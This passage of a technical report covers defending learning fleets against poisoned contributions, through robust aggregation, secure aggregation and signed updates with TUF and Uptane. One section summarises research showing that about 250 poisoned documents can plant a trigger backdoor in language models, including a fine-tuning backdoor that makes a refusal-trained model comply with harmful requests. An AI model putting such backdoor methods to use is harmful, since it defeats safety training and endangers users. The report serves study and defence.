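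These results cover only general damage, and the authors don't claim to have tested backdoors. The 8 attackers among 80,000 in the 2018 word-prediction experiment were 0.01%, which is within the authors' realistic range for model poisoning. The 400 data poisoners were 0.5%, which is outside that range. The 2018 attack targeted a plain average, so a cap would have weakened it, but the general-damage results can't show by how much.

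Percentages drawn from huge phone fleets also don't apply well to small fleets. In the hypothetical company's fleet of 10,000 robots, 0.01% is one robot, which a thief could steal. In a group of 100 hospitals, one compromised member is 1%. Shejwalkar and colleagues discuss groups of this size and find data poisoning completely ineffective against them. They set model poisoning aside because banks and hospitals are bound by contracts and maintain their software professionally. That argument is reasonable for a bank but weaker for scattered farm machines or delivery robots.

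### Fake devices and later attacks

Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator keeps fake devices out. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, drop that assumption. Their attacker runs fake phones on a computer, using the emulators that app developers use for testing, and doesn't need to break into any real ones. If the server accepts the fake phones, controlling a large share of the participating devices becomes much cheaper.

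They also found that earlier attacks often pushed a parameter up in one round and down in the next, which cancelled out much of the damage. Their attack keeps pushing the model in one direction, and uses less force when a defence seems to be blocking it. The attacker doesn't need to know which defence the server uses or what data the genuine devices hold.

In most of their tests, 240 fake devices joined 1,200 genuine ones, so one device in six was fake. The researchers tested five data sets, each with a plain average and with eight defences, including a cap on the size of changes. The error rate rose by between 16 and 91 percentage points, and in 29 of the 45 combinations the model did little better than random guessing, or worse. The contrast with the 2021 results comes largely from the proportion of attackers, since one in six is more than a thousand times 0.01%.

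The disagreement therefore depends on how hard it is to enrol a fake device. Google's production system, described earlier, used remote attestation to check that each phone was genuine, and an emulator ought to fail that check. A fleet that admits any device with the right app does not have this protection. The delivery company is better placed than either, because it builds its own robots and could give each one a secret key at the factory. An attacker would then have to steal keys or robots one at a time.

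*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) describes an attacker between these extremes, who breaks into a few genuine devices and uses their data to generate realistic synthetic data for a cheaper attack. Houmansadr, who also co-wrote the 2021 study, and his new colleagues complain that conflicting assumptions about attackers have confused the field. *BadSampler* (2024), another attack paper, similarly criticizes unrealistic numbers of devices and attackers.

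The strongest recent attack results rely on assumptions that favour the attacker. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) broke 13 defences against backdoors with at most four malicious devices out of 20, and sometimes with just one. Its attacker sees every honest contribution before sending its own and knows exactly how the server will combine them. The paper deliberately assumes this worst case, as cryptographers do, because a defence that survives it should also survive weaker attackers. The paper's own combined defence survived in every test. The broken defences show that a few malicious devices can be enough when the group is small and the attacker has this much information, but not that one phone in ten million could do the same.

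*SecureDyn-FL* (2026), a study of intrusion detection for connected devices, also assumes a very strong attacker, testing its defence at an attack rate of 50%.

There is even less evidence for vehicles. In *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles*, Higgins, Jha and colleagues (2025) warn that an attacker who captured a large part of a fleet could supply false data, which the system might accept because so many cars agreed. They didn't test this possibility.

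On this evidence, a handful of compromised devices is unlikely to ruin a very large fleet's model if the server limits the size of each device's update and keeps out fake devices. Backdoors are more worrying because they require fewer compromised devices and can pass the operator's tests. Small fleets are also more exposed, since each device makes up a larger share of the fleet.

### When the fleet pools raw data

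If devices upload raw data, each false example enters the training set directly. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that, for language models, a larger training set did not dilute a fixed number of false examples enough to make them harmless. The researchers were mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

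The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The backdoor worked if the finished model wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish. They measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as a successful attack.

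The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, with 600 million, even though it had trained on over 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, which made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

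Earlier work assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. Inserting only 250 is much easier, especially since the text comes from the public web. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text of Wikipedia.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a general language model into an assistant. The researchers trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, but added poisoned examples in which it complied whenever a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. They got similar results with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

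A plausible reason is that clean data don't counteract a backdoor. To make a model misread ordinary stop signs, false examples have to outweigh the many correct pictures. A rare trigger phrase appears almost nowhere in the clean data, so the model learns how to respond to it only from the poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text.

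Their finding has limits. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the main experiments tested only whether a trigger could make the model produce gibberish, which is more a nuisance than a danger. More complex behaviour, such as a harmful action in a particular situation, might need more examples. In a separate test, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. The researchers didn't test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the safety training that companies apply before release, and they say they haven't demonstrated a successful attack from start to finish.

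The number 250 can't be carried over to a driving model, which learns from video and steering commands. But the experiments give an operator reason to count poisoned examples as well as calculate their percentage. One delivery robot could record 250 short clips in a day and still contribute only a tiny share of the fleet's data. Limiting how many examples each robot may contribute would force the attacker to use more robots. Shejwalkar and colleagues found such a limit very effective against general damage in federated learning, but didn't test it on backdoors.

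### Real cases

The best-known real cases involve pooled data, not federated learning. MITRE ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes Microsoft's chatbot Tay. In March 2016, Twitter users bombarded Tay with abusive messages, and it began to post abuse of its own. Microsoft withdrew it within a day, apologised for the posts and blamed a coordinated attack. The posts were public, but it is less clear how much Tay had learned from users, because they could also get it to repeat their words on command.

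Another entry in the catalogue concerns VirusTotal, a service to which people upload suspicious files and from which security companies draw samples. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, which is malware that locks files and demands payment. They traced the rise to a batch of near-identical files made with a tool for rewriting program code. Some of the files couldn't run, yet security products still assigned them to the same family. The files are good evidence that somebody had flooded VirusTotal with altered samples, but they don't show who did it, why, or whether any company's detector became worse as a result.

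Gmail's spam filter is closer to a fleet, because reports from individual users help train a filter that protects all of them. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts within a few months to skew the filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate mail. Google could see the false reports, so its account is good evidence that attackers try this against a working system, but outsiders cannot check how much these reports changed the filter.

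## Can the operator filter out bad contributions, and when is it better to learn alone?

The size cap in the previous section limits how far one device can move the shared model, but every device's change still enters the average. A stricter remedy, called robust aggregation, replaces the average with a rule that gives little or no weight to changes far from the rest. Researchers call a device that may send anything, through malice or malfunction, a Byzantine device.

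### The median, the trimmed mean and Krum

Suppose that ten robots report these changes to one parameter:

0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, −20, −20

The eight honest changes average 1.0. The two attackers' changes lower the plain average of all ten to −3.2, so the parameter moves far in the wrong direction.

To find the median, the server sorts the changes and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if there is an even number. Here the fifth and sixth are 0.9 and 1.0, so the median is 0.95. For a trimmed mean, the server sorts the changes, drops a fixed number from each end and averages the rest. Dropping two from each end removes both −20s, but also 1.1 and 1.2. The remaining six also average 0.95. A real model has many parameters, and the server repeats the calculation for each one.

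Krum works on whole changes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of these methods, describe it as the first rule of its kind with a proof that it withstands Byzantine devices. It treats each device's full list of parameter changes as a point in space and selects the one point that lies closest to its neighbours. With n devices and at most f attackers, each point gets a score:

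score = sum of the squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other points

In the example, n − f − 2 is 6. The six nearest neighbours of a 1.0 are the other 1.0, both 0.9s, both 1.1s and either 0.8 or 1.2, so its score is 0 + 4 × 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.08. The 0.9s and 1.1s score 0.11, and 0.8 and 1.2 score 0.28. Each −20 has the other −20 at distance zero, but its five remaining neighbours are honest changes more than 20 away, so its score is about 2,188. Krum therefore returns 1.0. The two attackers don't gain enough by sending the same number, because each score counts six neighbours and only one of them is the other attacker. The drawback is computing time, since the server has to compare every pair of devices, which means 45 pairs for ten devices but about half a million for 1,000.

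The median and trimmed mean were 0.95 instead of the honest average of 1.0 because the attackers shifted the middle of the list. Patient attackers can exploit this. In one well-known attack, which Zhang and colleagues included in their benchmark, the attackers send values only slightly off the honest average. No single round looks suspicious, but the errors add up over many rounds.

All three rules also need an honest majority. If six of the ten robots sent −20, the median would be −20. For f attackers among n devices, Zhang and colleagues give the condition as 2f + 1 < n for the median and trimmed mean, and 2f + 2 < n for Krum. With ten devices, the median and trimmed mean therefore tolerate at most four attackers, and Krum at most three. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) explain in *Robust Distributed Learning* that no algorithm can give a meaningful guarantee once attackers make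 up half the devices. The server then has two groups of equal size and cannot tell which one is honest.

This limit applies to the devices in each round, so it matters how many the server draws. If attackers control a fifth of a large fleet and the server draws ten devices at random, at least half of those drawn will be attackers in about 3% of rounds. If it draws 100, this will practically never happen.

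### Honest devices that look like attackers

A filter works only from the numbers the robots send. Suppose the robot that sent 1.2 has spent the week in flooded streets and sends 5.0 instead. The honest average rises to 1.475, but the median and trimmed mean stay at 0.95, and Krum still picks 1.0. All three rules would give the same results if the robot had sent 500. Rare events are the main reason to pool data, yet these rules discard what this robot learned in the flood.

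*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) measured how much accuracy filtering can lose in a simulation with no attackers. Twenty devices learned to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images, altered so that some digits were much rarer than others. When every device held the same mix of digits, all the rules tested reached at least 97.7% accuracy. When the devices held different mixes, the plain average still reached 98.8%, but Krum fell to 89.9% and the median to 80.4%. The models trained with Krum and the median had learned only the two or three most common digits.

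Attackers can exploit the same weakness without sending anything unusual. In the paper's "mimic" attack, every attacker copies the change sent by one honest device, so that change is counted several times. No filter can reject the copies as abnormal without also rejecting the original. With five attackers among 25 devices and uneven data, accuracy fell to 37.3% with Krum and 64.3% with the median, but was 92.7% with the plain average. The operator would have been better off with no filter against this attack, although a plain average would have given no protection against the two robots that sent −20.

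The paper's remedy is bucketing, which shuffles the devices into small groups, averages the changes within each group and applies the filter to those averages. The averages are more alike than the individual changes, so the filter is less likely to discard a change from an unusual but honest device. With groups of two, accuracy under the mimic attack rose to 53.2% for Krum and 78.6% for the median.

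However, one attacker can spoil a whole group. If the ten robots form five pairs, the two attackers may spoil two of the five. If the robots form groups of three with one left over, the attackers may spoil two of the four groups, which leaves no honest majority. *Fixing by Mixing* offers a related step that blends each change with those most similar to it. According to *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026), both steps require more computation and can lower the share of attackers the server can tolerate.

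The method that did best in Karimireddy and colleagues' tests is a version of the size cap. It keeps every device's change but limits how far each one can lie from a reference point, such as the result of the previous round. Without attackers it matched the plain average, and under the mimic attack it reached 91.5%. The operator has to choose the distance limit, and the right limit depends on how much the honest devices differ.

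These results matter for vehicle fleets because roads and weather differ a lot between cars. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (Medam, 2026) uses Krum and the median to keep poisoned changes out of an attack detector that cars train together. The paper proposes an architecture but reports no tests, so it offers no evidence that the two rules would work on such varied data.

### How much error is unavoidable?

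Better filters can reduce this problem but can't remove it, because a strange change sent to the server may come from an attacker, whom the server should ignore, or from a device with rare and valuable data. Karimireddy and colleagues used this ambiguity to prove that some error must remain, and Allouah and colleagues later proved a sharper version.

Their result uses two standard ideas. The loss is a number that measures a model's errors on some data, and training tries to make it small. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the parameters change, and its length is the steepness of that rise. Devices with different data have different gradients. Allouah and colleagues assume that the honest devices differ by no more than this:

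average squared distance of the honest gradients from their mean ≤ G² + B² × (length of the mean gradient)²

G measures the disagreement that remains even at the best shared model, where the mean gradient is zero. B measures how quickly disagreement grows away from that point. A guarantee is then possible only if

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

and even when this holds, the guaranteed excess loss can't be smaller than

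(1/8μ) × f × G² ÷ (n − (2 + B²) × f)

The excess loss is the honest devices' average loss under the trained model, minus the lowest they could have had. The constant μ describes how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum. For ten devices with two attackers, the formulas give:

| B² | Attackers must stay below | Smallest excess loss that any method can guarantee, in units of G²/8μ |
|---|---|---|
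| 0 | 1/2 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1/5 | No guarantee, since two in ten is already a fifth |

When honest devices differ in this way, the familiar limit of one half is therefore too generous.

The proof compares two possible fleets. In one, the first n − f devices are honest, and in the other, the last n − f are. The server receives the same messages in both cases, but the best model for one honest group is poor for the other, so any model the server chooses will be wrong in at least one case. Longer training doesn't help, because it doesn't reveal which devices are honest. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses a similar pair of indistinguishable problems to derive its own lower bound.

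The bound holds for the worst fleet that fits the assumptions, so a particular fleet may do better. The bound also assumes that the loss is smooth and strongly convex, shaped like a single bowl. Neural networks don't meet this assumption because their loss has many valleys.

Karimireddy and colleagues found an exception when a model has enough parameters to fit every honest device's data at once. All the honest gradients then shrink to zero at the same point, so G is zero. The honest devices agree more and more as training goes on, which makes attackers easier to spot, and the remaining error can disappear if attackers are few enough. They consider this condition typical of large neural networks. It is plausible for robots that differ only in the streets they drive, since one large model can learn about both dry and flooded kerbs. But it fails when the same input calls for different answers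 on different devices. For example, a vibration that is normal with one type of wheel may indicate a fault with another.

### Secure aggregation hides what a filter inspects

To filter out bad contributions, the operator has to inspect each device's change, but a change can reveal something about the data used to produce it. Secure aggregation protects the device's owner by letting the server compute the sum of the changes without access to any individual change.

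A common method uses random masks that cancel out. Take the three robots from the first section, with changes of +0.03, −0.01 and +0.04, and call them A, B and C. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one robot adds to its change and the other subtracts. Suppose that A and B agree on 5, A and C on 2, and B and C on 7:

A sends 0.03 + 5 + 2 = 7.03

B sends −0.01 − 5 + 7 = 1.99

C sends 0.04 − 2 − 7 = −8.96

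The three numbers add up to 0.06, the true total. Real systems draw the masks from such a wide range that each number looks random by itself.

Now suppose that B is an attacker and uses −30 instead of −0.01. The server receives −28 from B, which looks no stranger than the −8.96 from C. The total of −29.93 shows that something went wrong but not which robot was responsible, so the server can only abandon the round. It can't compute a median or a Krum score, or apply the size cap that the reassuring results in the previous section depended on. Honest robots could apply the cap themselves before adding their masks, but an attacker's robot would skip that step.

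Researchers have proposed several ways to combine privacy with filtering. One is to make each device attach a cryptographic proof that its hidden change is smaller than the cap. This restores the cap but requires extra computing on every device, and a small change can still come from false data. Another is to run secure aggregation within small groups and take the median of the group totals. As in bucketing, a larger group hides its members better but lets one attacker spoil more contributions.

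A third option is protected hardware, which Google's newer keyboard system already uses to process phone uploads. An approved program running there could in principle inspect every contribution and release only the filtered result. Phone owners would then have to trust the processor's maker and whoever checks the program.

In *Zero-Trust Federated Learning for Connected Aftermarket Devices*, Puppala (2026) combines secure aggregation with checks on devices for add-on vehicle electronics, such as diagnostic plugs. Before accepting a contribution, the coordinator checks its size, its direction, its effect on test data and how recently the device proved that its software was genuine. All but the last check require access to the individual contribution, so some person or system must still be trusted with that access. In a simulation where a fifth of the selected devices were hostile, the system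 detected 84.2% of attempts to abuse the update process. All the data were synthetic, and Puppala doesn't claim that the results would hold in the field.

### A benchmark of attacks and defences

Developers usually test a new filter against a few attacks they chose themselves. Zhang and colleagues instead ran 15 attacks against 17 defences under the same conditions. They used the MNIST digits, the CIFAR-10 photographs and two training methods, in which the server combined the devices' changes either after every training step or after several local steps. They also compared even data, where each device held the same mix of images, with uneven data. In total, they tested 2,040 combinations.

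The table gives average accuracy under the eight model-poisoning attacks, with the server combining changes after every step. Without an attack, accuracy in this setting, averaged over the defences, was 93.7% to 96.9% on MNIST and 63.0% to 74.7% on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | MNIST, even data | MNIST, uneven data | CIFAR-10, even data | CIFAR-10, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71.2% | 47.0% | 57.4% | 51.1% |
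| Size cap | 82.6% | 61.8% | 65.8% | 63.5% |
| Krum | 70.4% | 45.5% | 65.8% | 43.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6% | 39.8% | 62.6% | 56.1% |
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% | 71.4% | 61.0% |
| DnC | 95.1% | 66.1% | 75.2% | 52.3% |
| FLAME | 94.4% | 55.0% | 74.6% | 51.7% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% | 75.4% | 69.3% |

DnC finds the direction in which the changes vary most and discards the devices whose changes are outliers in that direction. FLAME groups changes that point the same way, caps their size and adds random noise. With evenly distributed data, these two methods and the median performed well. With uneven data on MNIST, the median and FLAME lost most of their advantage, while DnC kept most of its lead over the plain average, although its accuracy fell to 66.1%. On CIFAR-10 with uneven data, DnC and FLAME did barely better than the plain average. Krum did worse than the plain average with uneven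 data on both datasets.

FLTrust was the most reliable because the server compares the devices' changes with one it computes each round from its own small, clean data set. Devices whose changes point in a similar direction get more weight, and those whose changes point the opposite way get none. A robot company's staff could collect such a data set. But if they didn't think to include flooded kerbs, a robot that had learned about them might get little weight, so the company would still have to anticipate rare events when choosing the clean data.

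The ranking was different for data poisoning, where most of the attacks planted backdoors. With a plain average, the attacker's chosen error appeared in 76.7% of the targeted MNIST tests. The size cap reduced this only to 75.6%, while Krum reduced it to 29.1%, FLAME to 22.2% and FLTrust to 18.8%. A cap can therefore be a fair defence against general damage and still leave most backdoors working. Uneven data hurt here too. Krum let through 11.7% in one setting with even data and 39.0% in the same setting with uneven data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no defences are robust against either kind of poisoning when data is uneven.

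Bucketing, which was meant for uneven data, had the lowest average accuracy of any defense against model poisoning, at 38.5% on MNIST. This conflicts with the improvements that Karimireddy and colleagues reported. The benchmark paired bucketing with Krum, which had performed worst with it in the earlier tests under the mimic attack. Bad updates may also have contaminated so many groups that the honest ones were no longer a majority, but the published averages aren't enough to determine the cause.

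Some low scores may also be due more to poor settings than to the methods themselves. One defence, FoolsGold, did well on MNIST with uneven data but failed to run on CIFAR-10 because its settings didn't suit the new task. Every simulated device also took part in every round. In a fleet of millions, the server would rarely select a given attacker, so the benchmark is a better guide to a group of hospitals or a small robot fleet than to a phone keyboard.

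### Learning partly alone

If filters work poorly when devices differ, a device might do better to rely less on the fleet. Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, worked out how much less. In their scheme every device trains its own model to minimise

(1 − λ) × its own loss + λ × the fleet's loss

The fleet's loss here is the average loss over the honest devices, and λ is between 0 and 1. The device learns alone when λ = 0 and participates fully in ordinary federated learning with a filter when λ = 1.

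A device can't identify which of the others are honest, so it has to estimate the second term. At each step it sends its current model to all the others, and each returns the gradient of its own loss for that model, except that attackers may return anything. The device filters the replies, for instance with a trimmed mean. It then updates its model using a weighted average of the filtered result and its own gradient, with weights λ and 1 − λ respectively.

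Raising λ lets the device draw on more data, so chance peculiarities of its own small sample matter less. But it also makes the device rely more on fleet data that may not suit it, and it gives attackers more influence. In the paper's upper bound on the training error, the term due to attackers is proportional to λ², so halving λ cuts that term to a quarter.

The simplest case in the paper is estimating an average. Suppose that each robot's fault monitor needs to know the normal temperature of its own motor. It has a few noisy readings, and it can combine their average with a filtered average from the fleet:

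estimate = (1 − λ) × own average + λ × filtered fleet average

For a large fleet, the λ that minimises the paper's bound on the error is approximately

best λ = s ÷ [(1 + κ) × s + d² + κ × Δ²]

Here s is the variance of a single reading divided by the number of readings, so it is large when the robot has little data of its own. The quantity d is the distance between this robot's true temperature and the honest fleet's average, and Δ² is the average of d² over all honest robots. The quantity κ measures how badly attackers can mislead the filter. Allouah and colleagues set it to f/(n − 2f) when they compared the formula with simulations.

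Their standard simulation had 600 devices with 20 readings each and a standard deviation of 15, so s = 225/20 = 11.25. If the temperatures are in degrees and this robot is a typical one, the formula gives these values:

| Attackers among 600 | No difference between robots | Typical difference of 2 degrees | Typical difference of 4 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
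| 150 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.28 |

The best λ falls as the number of attackers grows, as the robots become less alike, and as a robot collects more data. With 100 attackers and a typical difference of 2 degrees, it drops from 0.59 to 0.18 when the robot takes 200 readings instead of 20.

In the simulations, attackers reversed the sign of what they should have sent. The λ that gave the smallest error followed much the same pattern as the formula. Even with 150 attackers, a quarter of the fleet, a device that chose λ well had half the error of one that learned alone, so there was no reason to leave the fleet entirely.

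For models that sort inputs into two classes, such as "normal" and "faulty", Allouah and colleagues derive a rougher formula:

best λ ≈ (√(complexity ÷ m) − Φ) ÷ ((f/n) × G²), limited to the range from 0 to 1

Complexity measures how many different patterns the type of model can fit, m is the number of examples on each device, and Φ measures how far the device's data differ from the honest fleet's. G² is again the disagreement between honest gradients. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms, so it shows the direction of each effect but isn't suitable for setting λ on a real device.

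Learning alone is better when Φ is larger than √(complexity ÷ m), and the best λ is then 0 however many attackers there are. The fleet's data differ too much from the device's own to help, because the device already has enough data for such a simple model. As an invented example, suppose the complexity is 100, each device has m = 10,000 examples, Φ = 0.04 and G² = 2. The first line of the formula gives 0.1 − 0.04 = 0.06. The best λ is 0.06 ÷ 0.2 = 0.3 if a tenth of the devices are hostile, and 0.15 if a fifth are. With 100,000 examples per device, √(complexity ÷ m) falls to about 0.03, which is less than Φ, so the device should learn alone.

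The team tested these predictions with 20 devices, first on a data set of phishing websites with a simple statistical model, and then on MNIST with a small neural network. They varied the number of attackers, the amount of data per device and how unevenly they divided it. They scored each device on new data with the same mix of classes as its own. With nine attackers, just under the limit of one half, the accuracy of full collaboration fell below 50%, even though the server used one of the strongest available filters. With three or six attackers and little data per device, a λ strictly between 0 and 1 gave the best accuracy on MNIST. In the phishing tests, the more data each device had, the fewer attackers it took for learning alone to be better.

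### Where the theory may not fit a real fleet

The proofs for classification assume a smooth, bowl-shaped loss. The MNIST network doesn't have one, so its results are evidence that the pattern extends beyond the cases the proofs cover. The proofs also assume that honest gradients never differ by more than a fixed limit G, whatever the model's parameters. The same group's *Robust Distributed Learning* had criticised this assumption a year earlier because it fails even when fitting a straight line by least squares. The 2024 paper restricts the parameters to a bounded region, which makes the assumption easier to satisfy, but G may then be so large that the bound is barely informative.

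Other assumptions are that each device draws its examples independently from a source that doesn't change, and that all devices have the same number of examples. A robot's video breaks the first assumption, because successive frames are nearly identical and the streets change over the year. Busy robots also collect more examples than idle ones, which breaks the second.

The procedure would also require a lot of computation and communication in a large fleet. Every device runs its own training and needs a reply from every other device at every step, so 10,000 robots would send about 100 million replies per step. Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't efficient and present it mainly as a way to study the trade-off. Each robot would also end up with a different model, so the company could no longer test one candidate before releasing it to all of them.

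Choosing λ is also difficult because the formula requires the share of attackers, which nobody knows. The researchers tried a range of values and compared the results afterwards. A robot could do something similar by setting aside part of its own data and keeping the λ that works best on it. But that data will almost never include a flooded kerb or an attacker's trigger, so the robot could choose a λ that relies little on the fleet only because it has not yet met the events for which it needs the fleet most.

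This problem is smaller for a fault monitor that learns the normal temperature of one motor. The theory favours a low λ here because the model is simple, readings arrive all day, and motors differ. A driving model is complex and depends on examples that one robot may never collect, so it has more to gain from the fleet even when some contributors are hostile.

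## How does a device know that an update is genuine, current and safe?

Once the company has trained a new driving model, it has to send the file to 10,000 robots. Before installing the file, each robot has to check whether the company released it, whether it is the newest release, and whether the model will drive well. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis call these authenticity, freshness and content trust. A digital signature shows only who released the file, though people often treat a signed update as a safe one.

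### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit number. Changing a single parameter of the driving model changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same hash. A robot that has the correct hash can therefore check its download by computing the download's hash and comparing the two. This check does not stop an attacker if the hash arrives by the same route as the file, because an attacker who replaces one can replace the other.

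Digital signatures let a robot check that an update is genuine. The company keeps a private key secret and installs the matching public key in every robot at the factory. For each release, the company writes a manifest, a short list of the files and their hashes, and signs it with the private key. The robot checks the signature with the public key, then hashes each file and compares the result with the manifest. If both checks pass, the robot has exactly the files that somebody with the private key approved.

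Someone who steals the signing key can produce a valid signature, and attackers have hijacked companies' update channels. A plain signature also doesn't expire, so last year's driving model still has a valid signature today.

### Rollback, replay and freeze attacks

*PEP 458* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2013) proposes a safer way to distribute packages from PyPI, the public index of Python software. It describes how an updater that checks only signatures can fail even when no key is stolen. An attacker on the network can keep offering the file the device already has, an older and less secure one, or one that is newer than the installed file but not the latest.

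Suppose version 41 of the driving model has a known flaw that version 42 repairs, and an attacker has kept a copy of version 41. In a rollback attack, the attacker sends that copy to a robot that already runs version 42. This is one use of replay, which means resending a genuine old message. If the robot still runs version 41, the attacker can instead block any notice of version 42 from reaching it, which is a freeze attack.

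A sequence number in the signed manifest stops the rollback. The robot remembers the number of its installed version and refuses any release whose number isn't higher. But in a freeze, the robot receives nothing newer to compare. The usual remedy is for the company to sign a fresh statement at regular intervals, saying which version is current and when the statement expires. The robot becomes suspicious once its latest statement runs out:

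longest unnoticed freeze = expiry time of the last genuine statement − time when the attack began

If each statement expires after two days, an attacker can hide version 42 for at most two days. After that, the robot can raise an alarm, but it can't get the update while the attacker controls its connection. To detect the expiry, the robot needs a clock that the attacker can't set back.

### The Update Framework, role by role

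The Update Framework (TUF) is a published design that combines these checks and limits the damage from stolen keys. Work on it began in late 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. TUF divides signing among four roles, each with one or more keys and a threshold, which is the number of different keys that must sign a file before a device accepts it.

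The root role signs the list of keys that devices should trust for every role, including root itself. A robot leaves the factory with a copy of this list. The company keeps the root keys offline and uses them only to replace keys.

The targets role signs the list of files that robots may install, with the size and hash of each. It can delegate part of the work, for example by letting the motor supplier sign only motor software.

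The snapshot role signs a record of the current version number of each targets list. This prevents a mix-and-match attack, in which the attacker combines genuine files that never belonged to the same release, such as a new driving model and old camera settings.

The timestamp role signs a statement of what is current, which contains the hash of the newest snapshot list. An automated process renews this statement frequently, so the role's key has to be online.

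A robot that checks for updates goes through the roles in a fixed order:

1. It looks for newer root lists and accepts each one only if enough of the old root keys and enough of the new ones have signed it. It then checks that the latest list hasn't expired.
2. It downloads the timestamp statement and checks the signature, version number and expiry date. If the version number hasn't changed, there is no update and the robot stops.
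3. It downloads the snapshot list, compares it with the hash in the timestamp statement, and checks that no version number has gone down.
4. It checks the targets list against the snapshot list in the same way.
5. It downloads the driving model, stops at the listed size so that an attacker can't fill its storage, and compares the hash.

Because the lists depend on one another, most stolen keys are of little use on their own. The table applies the framework's rules and the key analysis in *PEP 458* to the robots. It assumes an attacker who controls the robot's connection and has stolen enough keys to meet the threshold for each role named.

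| Stolen keys | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| None | Block updates, or hide them until the last timestamp statement expires |
| Timestamp | Hide updates for longer, until one of the other signed lists expires |
| Snapshot only, or targets only | Nothing more, because the timestamp statement doesn't match the forged lists |
| Timestamp and snapshot | Also offer genuine files in combinations that the company never released |
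| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Install any software |
| Root | Install any software, after naming new keys for all the other roles |

Thresholds make the worst case less likely. Suppose a thief has a 1% chance of stealing any one root key in a given year, and the company requires two keys out of three. If the thefts are independent, the thief's chance of getting at least two is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. If all three keys are in the same safe, the chance is close to 1% again.

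If an attacker steals the timestamp, snapshot or targets keys, the company signs a new root list that omits them. But the robots receive that list as an update, so an attacker who controls the repository can withhold it until their old root list expires. If the attacker has stolen enough root keys, then according to the specification, the operator should assume that malware has already been installed, and safe recovery is nearly impossible. New root keys would have to reach the robots outside the update system, so the company would have to send technicians to 10,000 machines.

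The protection also depends on where an operator keeps the keys. PyPI's developers upload packages all day and expect them to be available at once, so *PEP 458* lets a server sign the everyday lists automatically. An attacker who broke into that server would have everything needed for a malicious update. A follow-up, *PEP 480* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2014), proposed that developers also sign their own packages. A robot company that releases a model once a month can instead keep the targets key in a safe and have an employee fetch it for each release, although an urgent repair then has to wait for that employee.

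*Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a blog post from the software-signing project Sigstore, calls the regular timestamps by far the most controversial part of the framework, because they address a narrow threat. The threat seems serious enough for a fleet, since a freeze leaves a known flaw unpatched while attackers work on it. But timestamps suit only devices that connect often. If a technician updates a fault monitor twice a year, each timestamp has to stay valid for about six months, and an attacker could hide an update for that long. Sequence numbers work without any connection, so an isolated monitor can always refuse older software, but it can't tell whether it has the newest version.

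Programmers can also leave out a check. GitHub's advisory *tough failure to detect delegated target rollback* (2025) reports that, before version 0.20.0, a TUF client from Amazon's cloud business checked for rollback in the main targets list but not in delegated ones. In the robot example, that client would have protected the driving model but left the supplier's motor software open to rollback.

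### Uptane, and the reduced check for weak controllers

A car contains many small computers, called electronic control units or controllers, which run parts such as the brakes and door locks. Uptane adapts TUF to this arrangement by using two repositories, each with its own root, targets, snapshot and timestamp roles.

The Image repository holds all the available software and signed lists describing it. The Director repository holds an inventory of every car and its controllers. A car sends the Director a signed report of its installed software, and the Director returns signed instructions listing what that car should install. The Director has to produce these instructions on demand, so it runs mostly on automated, online processes, which makes its keys easier to steal.

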